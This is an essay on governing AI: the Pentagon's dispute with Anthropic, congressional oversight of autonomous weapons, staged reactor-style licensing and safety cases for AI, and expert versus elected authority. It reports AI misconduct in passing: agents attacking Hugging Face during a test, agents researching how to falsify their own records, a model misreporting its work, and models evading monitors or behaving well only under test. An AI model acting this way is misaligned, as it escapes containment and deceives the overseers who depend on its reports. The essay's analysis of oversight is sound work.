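In 2026 Anthropic, one of the department's suppliers, tried to set a limit by contract. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the company wanted an assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Trump then tried to end the use of Claude across the federal government. Hegseth also moved to have Anthropic declared a supply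 chain risk, a label intended to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, and the company sued.

A serious democratic argument supports Hegseth's position. Voters choose the president, Congress and treaties limit what the armed forces may do, and nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier could add its own conditions, the military might have to follow a dozen sets of private rules, any of which could change when a company got a new owner. The presidential memorandum says public trust in the military rests on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process, and a company's conditions fall outside that chain.

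Anthropic can answer that it was deciding what to sell, not claiming authority over the armed forces, and that the Pentagon remained free to buy from a company with fewer objections or to build its own model. Limiting a contract to lawful uses also protects people less than it seems to, because US policy permits autonomous weapons. A contract that allowed all lawful uses would allow the use Anthropic objected to as soon as the department's own officials approved it.

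A company can refuse to sell a system, sell it with conditions, or sell it and keep the ability to switch it off. The government's objection is strongest in the last case. A vendor that could disable a drone during a mission would hold part of the commander's authority, and soldiers might die because of a decision made in a distant office.

The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That is reasonable, but the memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted inconsistently with its policies. Crowell & Moring read this as covering companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. On that reading, it would apply even to a supplier that states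 its conditions openly before signing and has no means of switching anything off.

Agencies may make exceptions for uncooperative software suppliers, but only for up to a year, and they must report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. By contrast, Directive 3000.09 sets no time limit on a waiver that lets an autonomous weapon skip the senior review.

The Pentagon is entitled to prefer a supplier that sets no conditions, but giving a company a label meant for saboteurs because it refused a contract term is much harder to justify. If a company can lose all its federal business by refusing, few will refuse, and the public will hear fewer objections from people who know the technology well. A supplier's refusal is still weak protection for anyone in the valley, because it works only until the company changes its mind or a competitor agrees to the Pentagon's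 terms.

### What Congress can see and stop

The Congressional Research Service describes three requirements, passed since 2023, that let Congress see some of the process. The secretary must tell the defense committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain why it was made. The secretary must also report to them each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The newest requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

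These requirements make it harder for the department to weaken the review in secret, and members of the committees may already know things about its record that the public doesn't. But the department does not need anyone's consent before it acts. Congress could respond by cutting off money or passing a law, which usually takes months and may mean overriding a veto.

The notices also don't cover the easiest way around the review, which is to label the drone semi-autonomous. A service that does this needs neither an approval nor a waiver, so it triggers no notice. The requirement to report changes to the directive wouldn't have covered the new targeting doctrine either, because the doctrine is a separate document.

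In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger measure as part of the annual defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the measure would write the existing review into law, so the department could no longer abolish the review by changing its own directive. It would also make "appropriate" human judgment more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected its targets. The measure would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and it would create a central record of failures and near misses.

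The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it wasn't trying to hold autonomous weapons back. Writing the existing review into law would still leave the decisions inside the department. The bill gives a larger role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Even with more duties, the office will have to rely on what a weapon's developers report if it doesn't have enough testers.

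The House version has a different emphasis. It includes a program for reporting AI incidents and, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, a framework to deploy AI models faster. The House passed its bill on 22 July, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed for reasons unrelated to the weapons rules. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Democratic leader cited military action involving Iran and the overall cost. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. The committee's text may therefore change a good deal or be dropped.

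### Should approval stay inside the chain of command?

The best reason to keep approval inside the chain of command is that a commander answers for how her forces use violence, and it would be odd to hold her responsible while outsiders chose her weapons. Reviewers also need secret information about how an enemy might deceive the drone, and publishing an error rate could help the enemy do it. In a war, a slow review can lead to deaths.

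Military officers also have their own reasons to reject a bad weapon, because a drone that misidentifies tanks may attack friendly ones. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. Rejecting a good weapon can also do harm. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

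But the officials who approve a weapon work for an organization that wants to win, and two of the under secretaries oversee the research and purchasing that produce it. Even honest officials can give too much weight to the weapon's benefits. Senior officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Anthropic made the same argument when it dropped its pause pledge, and every competitor can make it too.

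The chain of command gives an approval democratic authority only if people outside it can find out what officials approved. On Lazar's account, secrecy undermines the authority itself, much as it did for the town's secret constables. The military often needs secrecy, but that need didn't require the department to withhold an unclassified doctrine and doesn't prevent it from publishing how many weapons it has reviewed. Even if voters were fully informed, the farmer in the valley would have no say, because he can't vote in the United States. The laws of war still protect him, so whoever checks that the weapon complies with them shouldn't also be trying to get it into service.

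Congress could leave the decision to use force with commanders but take away part of their power to approve autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon would then need a finding from testers who have security clearances, report to Congress, and have a budget the department doesn't control. The testers could block a weapon but not order anyone to field it, and they would also check a sample of the weapons that the services had labeled exempt. Emergency waivers could continue but would expire after 90 days unless the testers had finished their work.

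Testers could be too cautious, since they would suffer little if soldiers went without a weapon they needed. The president could therefore have the power to overrule them in a signed document, and would have to notify Congress of their objection immediately. Someone who wants the weapon could still make the final decision, but that person would be an elected official.

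## Would stage-by-stage licensing, as used for nuclear reactors, work for AI?

The US Atomic Energy Commission used to promote nuclear power and also decide whether each reactor was safe enough to run, a conflict of interest much like the Pentagon's over weapons. Critics doubted that officials whose job was to build up an industry would reject its applications, and in 1974 Congress split the commission. Research and promotion went to another agency, while licensing went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which dates its founding to 1975.

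Reactor licensing appeals to people who worry about AI because a company must ask permission several times, with new evidence each time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, wants AI developers to have the layered protections of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He also thinks new rules won't be enough without a change of culture.

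### How a reactor gets its license

Under the older of two routes, a power company needs a construction permit and later an operating license. According to Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, 98% of the plants now operating in the United States took this route. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the steps. The company submits a report on the design, the site and what would happen in hypothetical accidents, and the NRC's staff check it against the regulations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, reviews the application separately and advises the five commissioners.

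The law requires the NRC to hold a public hearing before it grants the construction permit. One lawyer and two technical experts usually run the hearing, and members of the public can submit statements or ask to join as full parties. Once the design is final, the company applies for the operating license, and the staff and the committee review the plant again. This time the NRC holds a hearing only if someone whose interests the license might affect asks for one. Neighbors can therefore take part in the process without voting on the decision, which is close to what Fung and Gray want from the all-affected principle.

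A company on this route could finish building a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. In 1989 the NRC added a combined license, which authorizes construction and, if certain conditions are met, operation. The application must list the inspections and tests the company will carry out and the results that count as passing. The company can't start the reactor until the NRC finds that the plant meets every criterion. Before then, the public can request a hearing on whether it does, though the NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors* calls this a "very narrow opportunity".

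Vogtle Unit 3, a reactor in Georgia, was licensed this way. By January 2017, while construction was under way, the NRC's *New Reactors* listed Vogtle among the holders of combined licenses. According to the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*, the agency found on 3 August 2022 that Unit 3 had met all its criteria. The listed tests then stopped being legal requirements, and the NRC continued to oversee the plant under its ordinary rules.

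Under section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, an operator may also change the plant or its procedures without the NRC's prior approval unless, for example, the change would more than minimally raise the likelihood of an accident. The operator decides whether a change meets this test and keeps a record for inspectors. The FDA's change control plans are narrower because they list the permitted changes in advance.

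The NRC and its predecessor had issued 126 operating licenses when the agency published a brochure on licensing. According to the NRC, about 100 other plants had started the process but not finished it, "for various reasons". This suggests that a license is not a formality, although it doesn't show how many of those plants would have failed the review.

### Can a president undo the 1974 split?

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and weigh the benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. He also ordered it to cut the advisory committee to the minimum the law requires. In February, he had required independent agencies to send their significant regulations to the White House for review. In June, he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said Trump had given no cause.

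Some of this is defensible, since a deadline doesn't tell the commissioners what to decide, and a regulator that ignores the benefits of clean power may be too cautious. But a commissioner has a reason to approve reactors that the president wants if she might lose her job for slowing them down. Congress tried to remove that pressure in 1974. If Congress created an AI regulator on the same model, its independence would also depend on whether a president could dismiss its members at will.

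### Four approvals for an AI system

A legislature could adapt the reactor stages to AI by requiring a separate approval each time a system gets more access to the world.

| Step that needs approval | Evidence the applicant would need | How the regulator could withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|
| Train a more capable model | Results from smaller training runs; attempts to break out of the training computers; protection against theft | Order the developer to stop the run |
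| Let the developer's own staff use it | Tests of the finished model's abilities and behavior; monitoring that works | Cut off the model's tools and data |
| Release it to customers | Outside tests of how people could misuse it and how well the safeguards hold | Suspend the service |
| Let it act without review in a particular job | Error rates in that job; staff who can take the work back | Restore the human check |

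The developer would apply for the first three approvals, but the benefits office would have to apply for the last, because only the office knows what a wrong refusal does to its claimants. Nuclear regulation already divides approvals in a similar way. The NRC can certify a standard reactor design and approve a site independently of each other, and a company that combines the two doesn't have to argue the settled questions again. Similarly, one regulator could examine a model once, and hundreds of offices could rely on its findings while proving that their own use was safe.

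The NRC's certification of a reactor design lasts 15 years, and the agency can change it in that time only for a few reasons, such as a threat to public safety. An AI regulator should be able to reopen its findings much more easily, because users may discover a dangerous ability months after a model's release.

The analogy is weakest at the first stage. A reactor without fuel can't melt down, so a construction permit exposes the public to little danger. But a model can do harm before it is finished. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and another of its models reached a public chatbot during training. Permission to train is therefore more like permission to load fuel, but the developer has to request it before there is a finished model to examine.

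OpenAI's behavior suggests that AI training, at least, could be licensed in stages. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A regulator could approve a run up to a set point, examine the partly trained model, and then decide whether the developer may continue.

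### Safety cases

OpenAI has begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, for its models. Other safety-critical industries have used them for longer (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

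Suppose a developer argues that a training run won't harm anyone else's computers because the model rarely tries to break out, the training environment contains it when it does, and monitors stop it if containment fails. To use invented numbers, if each protection fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and can also hide its plans from the monitors, a single cause defeats two of the protections at once, and the chance that all three fail rises to one in 10,000. A safety case lets a reviewer look for common causes like this one, which are easy to miss in a list of test scores.

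On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. During these runs, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards its successes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

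*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes some demanding parts of the proposal. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissent looking for its flaws, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. After a serious incident, the company has to publish what it found. OpenAI would also keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do, which is a sensible precaution after agents at Hugging Face researched how to falsify theirs.

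This is much stricter than asking one executive to sign, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI requires other reviews at those stages. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

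In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to examine its models during training and internal use, partly to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether anyone would notice. These groups could become similar to the NRC's advisory committee, but that committee advises commissioners who can refuse a license, while Apollo's findings go to OpenAI, which would be the applicant, and, after possible redactions, to the public.

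### What Congress has considered

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about the models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organizations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

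The bill would therefore require licenses for reviewers but not for models. A power company can't start its reactor while the NRC has serious doubts, whereas an AI developer could go ahead unless the government established an imminent danger. The bill would also place the new official inside a department that exists partly to promote American business, a milder form of the arrangement Congress abandoned in 1974.

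In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. But at the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) still described AI legislation as largely stalled. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

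Senators discussed a draft that would have given the government the stronger power to block the release of certain models, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump had also suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI (Reuters, in Ya Libnan, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

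Amodei's outline of 30 November comes closest to licensing by stages. It would require risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and tests that could lead the government to block it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar thinks this is too weak and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. He has a point that licensing assumes some applications deserve approval. If nobody can show that a system is controllable, a strict licensing authority would refuse every application, which in practice would be hard to distinguish from Casar's ban.

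### Nobody can calculate an AI system's accident rate

Reactor engineers know many of the ways a plant can fail, and they can estimate how often a pump breaks or a valve sticks. They combine these estimates to calculate how likely an accident is, and the NRC can compare the result with a target. Since 1986, its policy has been that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents.

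AI has no equivalent. The June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe by casualties and damage, with thresholds much like those in the Illinois audit law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The reported definition describes the risk as "foreseeable" but doesn't specify an acceptable probability.

OpenAI's leaders have suggested basing capability limits partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and even a perfect measure of ability would not show how dangerous a model is. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

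Testing alone can't supply the missing probability. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one task in a million, a tester would need to run about three million tasks without any serious harm. The tasks would also have to resemble real use, and the agent would have to behave as if they were real.

Defenders of licensing can reply that regulators approved dozens of reactors before the NRC had a numerical safety target. Because they couldn't calculate every risk, they required backup systems, wide safety margins and containment buildings. An AI regulator could require sealed training computers, independent monitors and a tested way to shut the model down. This is a good reply, although one of those early reactors, at Three Mile Island, partly melted down in 1979. It supports using licensing to refuse systems that lack basic protections, but not telling the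 public that a licensed model is as safe as a licensed reactor.

### Copies and later changes

An AI model can be copied much faster than a reactor. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it on suitable computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Revoking the original developer's license would not affect these copies.

Licensing still works reasonably well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. That is easier than shutting down a fleet of reactors. Defenders of licensing can propose treating publication of the weights as a separate step that needs stronger evidence, since nobody can reverse it. The license could also require strong protection against theft of the weights. These measures would not control models that developers abroad have already published.

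Changes by the developer itself are easier to handle. A rule like section 50.59 could let the developer fix errors without approval but require a new application if an update gave the model new tools, removed a human check or raised the model's scores on dangerous abilities. But retraining to improve one skill can alter behavior elsewhere, so the developer would have to rerun its safety tests before deciding that a change was small.

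### Can a regulator keep up?

According to the NRC, SHINE Technologies applied in May 2013 for permission to build a medical isotope plant and received it in February 2016. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. It also reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a review as slow as SHINE's would usually last longer than a developer's lead.

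Suppose five developers each submit a new model every 60 days. If a review takes 90 days, the regulator has seven or eight reviews open at any time, which a well-funded agency could manage. If a review takes three years, the regulator has about 90 open, most of them for models that the applicants no longer want to sell.

Defenders reply that much of the review can happen early. The NRC's advisory committee begins its review at the start of the process, and an AI regulator could likewise follow a model through training. If every American company faced the same delay, none would fall behind another because of it, though foreign developers wouldn't have to wait. Amodei says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. A 90-day review with no early work could use up half of a six-month lead.

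A deadline would help, but its effect depends on what happens when the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposal for mandatory federal evaluation before release because evaluators couldn't block a model, and developers could release it if the evaluation ran late. Under such a rule, a legislature could end the scrutiny by underfunding the agency. A better rule would make the developer wait but let it ask a court to order the regulator to decide.

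### Who could afford a license?

A license can also protect the companies that already have one. A $20 million review would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 4% of that revenue, but would cost one with $50 billion only 0.04%. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, argues that the leading companies would write the rules under Amodei's plan and "close the club behind them". It is fair to suspect this of any company that asks for regulation just as it pulls ahead.

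The usual reply to concerns about the burden on startups is to exempt small firms. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that a coalition of startups called the audits in an Illinois bill an "expensive requirement", although the bill already exempted developers below a revenue threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal for preventive regulation aimed at the most sophisticated systems, which by its estimate only five to ten American firms could build. Most startups use those firms' models instead of training their own, so they would never have to apply for a license.

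An exemption based on revenue would miss a small laboratory that used investors' money to train a dangerous model before it had sold anything. Whether a developer needs a license should therefore depend on what its model can do, and fees should rise with revenue so that small developers can afford the same review. The older nuclear licensing process also included an antitrust review. An AI licensing law could include one too, so that someone other than the leading developers would check whether a safety rule was keeping competitors out.

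## Should experts or elected bodies have the last word?

A licensing agency for AI would employ unelected specialists. Suppose Congress creates one, and a developer applies to release a model that can find unknown flaws in other people's software. The agency's commissioners conclude that the model's safeguards are adequate, but most members of Congress have heard from worried hospitals in their districts and want to stop the release.

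The commissioners can point out that much of the decision is technical. For example, Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's cyberattack tests means little to someone who doesn't know how the testers chose the requests, and few voters or legislators have time to find out. Congress is also slow, as its stalled AI bills show. Its members need votes and campaign money, which gives companies and frightened constituents ways to pressure them.

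The legislators can reply that "adequate" means the remaining risk is worth taking, which isn't a purely technical judgment. The hospitals' patients will bear much of that risk, and a commissioner can understand the software perfectly without knowing how much danger those patients should accept for the sake of the developer's customers.

### Dahl's case against guardians

Political scientists had much the same argument about nuclear weapons. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Dahl (1985) attacks what he calls guardianship, an idea going back to Plato that a minority with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Dahl chose nuclear weapons because they seemed to be the strongest case for guardianship, since few subjects are as complicated and none could affect more people.

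Guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the public good. Dahl finds no reason to think that weapons specialists have more moral understanding than anyone else. Somebody has to decide whether a country may risk nuclear war to deter one, and whether it should destroy an enemy's cities after losing its own. Training in physics or strategy doesn't answer these questions, and Dahl suspects it may dull people's sensitivity to them.

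Dahl also thinks specialists know less about their own subject than they claim. American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. In 1982 the center responsible for warning of an attack on North America still had no reliable emergency power supply. Dahl also cites a review of forecasting research in which experts predicted events little better than laypeople, if at all. These examples show that experts make mistakes, but not that voters would have made fewer. The forecasting research is also old, and it is more relevant to predicting a catastrophe than to reading a test result.

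Dahl's argument about risk is stronger because it would hold even if the experts made no mistakes. He imagines two strategies. The first is likely to prevent nuclear war, but if war comes, it kills nearly every American. The second is less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second. The expected loss is 10% of the population under both. Someone who knew every probability exactly would still have to judge whether losing the whole population is more than four times as bad as losing a quarter of it. An AI agency would face the same kind of choice if one policy led to frequent small incidents and another to a slight chance of a very large one.

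None of this rules out an expert agency. Dahl objects to people giving up power permanently, which he distinguishes from delegating power they can take back. But in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, he adds that people who know too little to set safe terms for a delegation have in practice lost control. This is a real danger with AI, because voters might not notice that an agency had approved ten dangerous models if, by luck, none had yet caused a disaster. An aviation regulator's failures are easier to notice because planes crash.

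### Does being right entitle anyone to rule?

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) concedes more to the experts than Dahl does. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, but most citizens have never consented to their government, so its power needs some other justification.

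Estlund thinks this justification has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including many mistaken ones, but not to views that are, for example, crazy or vicious. Even if the pope knew God's will, that wouldn't justify coercing atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund makes the same argument about economists, whom citizens can reasonably suspect of sharing a bias nobody has identified yet. People could suspect AI specialists for a more obvious reason, since many have worked for the companies they would be judging.

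Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could settle its laws by tossing a coin. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to find the truth. Elections and public debate similarly have to do better than chance. A legislature that voted on AI models without looking at the evidence would therefore weaken its own claim to obedience, so Estlund's theory gives elected bodies a strong reason to listen to experts.

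The philosopher Jason Brennan uses juries to argue for the other side. If a jury convicted a woman because she was Romanian, nobody would think she had to accept the verdict. Brennan's competence principle, which Practical Ethics quotes, holds that it is unjust for an incompetent or morally unreasonable body to decide to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to seriously alter their prospects. He applies this principle to electorates. In a comment on Econlib (2011), he denies inferring authority from expertise, because his principle only identifies who should *not* have power.

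That answers Estlund's objection logically, but if incompetent voters lose the vote, the remaining voters still rule everyone, and somebody has to write the test that separates the two groups. Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* allows that restricting the vote may be unjust too, because reasonable people could reject it, but argues that it is less unjust than letting everyone vote. A country also can't replace its electorate the way a court can replace a bad jury.

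Brennan's principle is more useful for judging single decisions. If Congress voted to release a model after reading only the developer's summary, the people endangered could fairly complain that an incompetent body had risked their lives. A rule against voting before independent testers publish their findings would address that complaint. Experts can be incompetent too. A panel of software engineers who had never met a housing claimant would be incompetent to approve automatic refusals of housing claims, however well they understood the model.

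Legislators also have to identify the experts. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority makes up for other people's unreliability, and that it fails if obeying the expert leaves them with much the same problem. A senator who can't assess a safety case may be no better at assessing the people who can. She could ask two rival teams to test the same model separately and explain where they disagree. She could also check the experts' track records, but no one has much of a track record in predicting AI catastrophes.

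### Would an AI agency meet Tucker's conditions?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has tried to work out how much power elected politicians may give to bodies like the Bank. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book in The American Interest, lists five conditions for delegating power to them.

The first is a clear goal that outsiders can monitor. A central bank's inflation target is a good example, because anyone can compare it with the published figures. "Keep the risk of an AI catastrophe low" is a bad one. Five years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely if the risk were 2% a year, and 99.5% likely if it were 0.1%, so Congress would learn very little from those years about whether the agency was doing its job. Congress could instead set a goal that people can check, such as releasing no model until outside testers have tried and failed to defeat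 its safeguards. Meeting that goal would be good evidence of compliance but only a rough measure of safety.

Political parties must also support the goal consistently. Nearly all politicians want to prevent a catastrophe, but they disagree about what to give up to do so. In 2026 the president promised not to stifle AI, while some Democrats wanted to ban the most powerful systems. An agency created by one party might lose its budget when the other took power.

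AI easily meets the third condition, that politicians have trouble keeping their own promises. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* explains that elected officials have short time horizons, so an independent body can sometimes make a more believable commitment. A president who had promised to block unsafe models would be tempted to allow a popular one just before an election, or just after a foreign competitor released something similar.

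Fourth, people must accept the agency's tools and be confident that they will work. Some probably would work, such as requiring developers to keep a model on secure computers and prove that they can shut it down. Confidence in tests of dangerous abilities is lower, since Anthropic found its own biological tests ambiguous. The agency also can't use a license to recall a model whose weights are already public.

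The last condition is that the agency shouldn't generally have to make big choices about who gains and loses or about the balance of political power. Tucker's later presentation, *Unelected Power* (2023), gives tax and social security as examples of such choices. By that standard, an agency could decide whether a model's safeguards stop criminals from attacking hospitals, but it shouldn't decide what counts as need in a benefits office or whether software should replace the caseworkers. The boundary will sometimes be unclear. The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* argues that only politics can settle what counts as political, so Congress would have to debate the agency's remit openly before creating it.

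Tucker distinguishes legitimacy problems that a better agency design could fix from those it couldn't. The problems of an agency limited to preventing catastrophic misuse look fixable, if Congress gives it a goal that people can check and both parties accept. The parties would not agree on a goal for an agency with power over every expansion of AI decision authority, however Congress designed it.

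### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Administrative law divides the work among different bodies. In the United States, Congress creates an agency and sets its goal and limits, which is more than an enabling statute does when it only permits an official to use a computer. The agency finds the facts, writes detailed rules and decides individual cases. Courts then check that the agency stayed within its powers and followed a proper procedure.

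*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) describes how US administrative law lets non-experts supervise experts. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Before making a rule, the agency generally has to publish a proposal and consider comments from the public, who may know things its staff don't. Judges who can't tell whether a decision about reactor steel was correct can still check whether the agency looked at the evidence and gave reasons. Those must be the agency's real reasons, not ones its lawyers thought of later.

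Caputo wants to apply these lessons to delegating AI governance to AI systems. Like an agency, an AI system may have more information than its supervisors and pursue different goals. He suggests that a system could study the evidence and propose when developers should run comprehensive safety evaluations, perhaps leaving the final decision to an accountable person. He would consider having humans design critical risk thresholds, or at least closely direct their design. But this division may be hard to maintain, because whoever decides when to look for a danger also affects which dangers anyone finds.

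He also hopes that researchers will be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning more fully than a court can inspect an official's. If they can, they might be more certain of its real reasons. This seems some way off, since in 2026 OpenAI's agents studied how to falsify their own records and GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its work.

Even perfect explanations wouldn't replace public approval. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) imagines an AI system called Landru that proposes better laws than politicians do and reflects what people want. Citizens eventually vote to let it make every decision. Slater compares them to an employer who tells an assistant to handle everything. The assistant does the employer no wrong, but something is missing because the employer no longer makes the decisions. Slater would let Landru draft policies as long as the community authorizes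 them and can understand what it is authorizing. The second requirement applies to human experts too. If no legislator can follow an agency's reasons for approving a model, a vote to confirm the approval adds little.

### The Supreme Court gives agencies less room

The major questions doctrine limits what an American agency could do about AI without new legislation. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. If the Department of Commerce claimed that an old trade law let it license frontier models, a court would probably ask the department to show where Congress had clearly given it that power.

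The other doctrine concerns unclear laws. From 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Suppose Congress told an AI agency to refuse models that pose an "unreasonable risk". If the agency found that a model helped testers break into 12 of 20 systems, courts would normally accept that finding. But judges would have the final say on what "unreasonable" means, unless Congress had clearly left that to the agency.

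Both doctrines are supposed to return important choices to elected legislators, but that works only if the legislators then make those choices. When an agency lacks the power to stop a release and Congress hasn't acted, the decision stays with the developer, who is neither elected nor independent.

### Commissioners whom the president can dismiss

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he claimed none of these grounds. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected such commissioners.

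The majority argued on democratic grounds that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to him and he must answer to the voters. In the majority's view, an agency outside the president's control does not become a neutral body of experts and may just become more obedient to Congress.

The dissenters replied that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. On the same day, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", and the dissenters asked why the Fed should be an exception. An AI agency would have no such tradition. It would make and enforce binding rules for companies, which the Court treats as executive power, so Congress probably couldn't protect the agency's commissioners from dismissal.

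The ruling shows a problem with asking whether "elected bodies" should prevail. Congress and the president are both elected, and here Congress had chosen to limit the president. The president's mandate is also not specific to AI, since someone who voted for him because of taxes or immigration hasn't expressed a view on whether a particular AI model is safe.

Congress still has some options, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. It could require a minimum number of commissioners for the agency to act, or more than a simple majority to approve anything. Suppose no party may hold more than three of the AI agency's five seats, and a license needs four votes. The president's party then couldn't approve a model alone. If the president dismissed the other two members, the remaining three couldn't approve a model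 until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement.

As with missed review deadlines, this protects the public only if developers have to wait while the agency can't act. But requiring four votes could let two stubborn commissioners block a safe model for reasons unrelated to safety.

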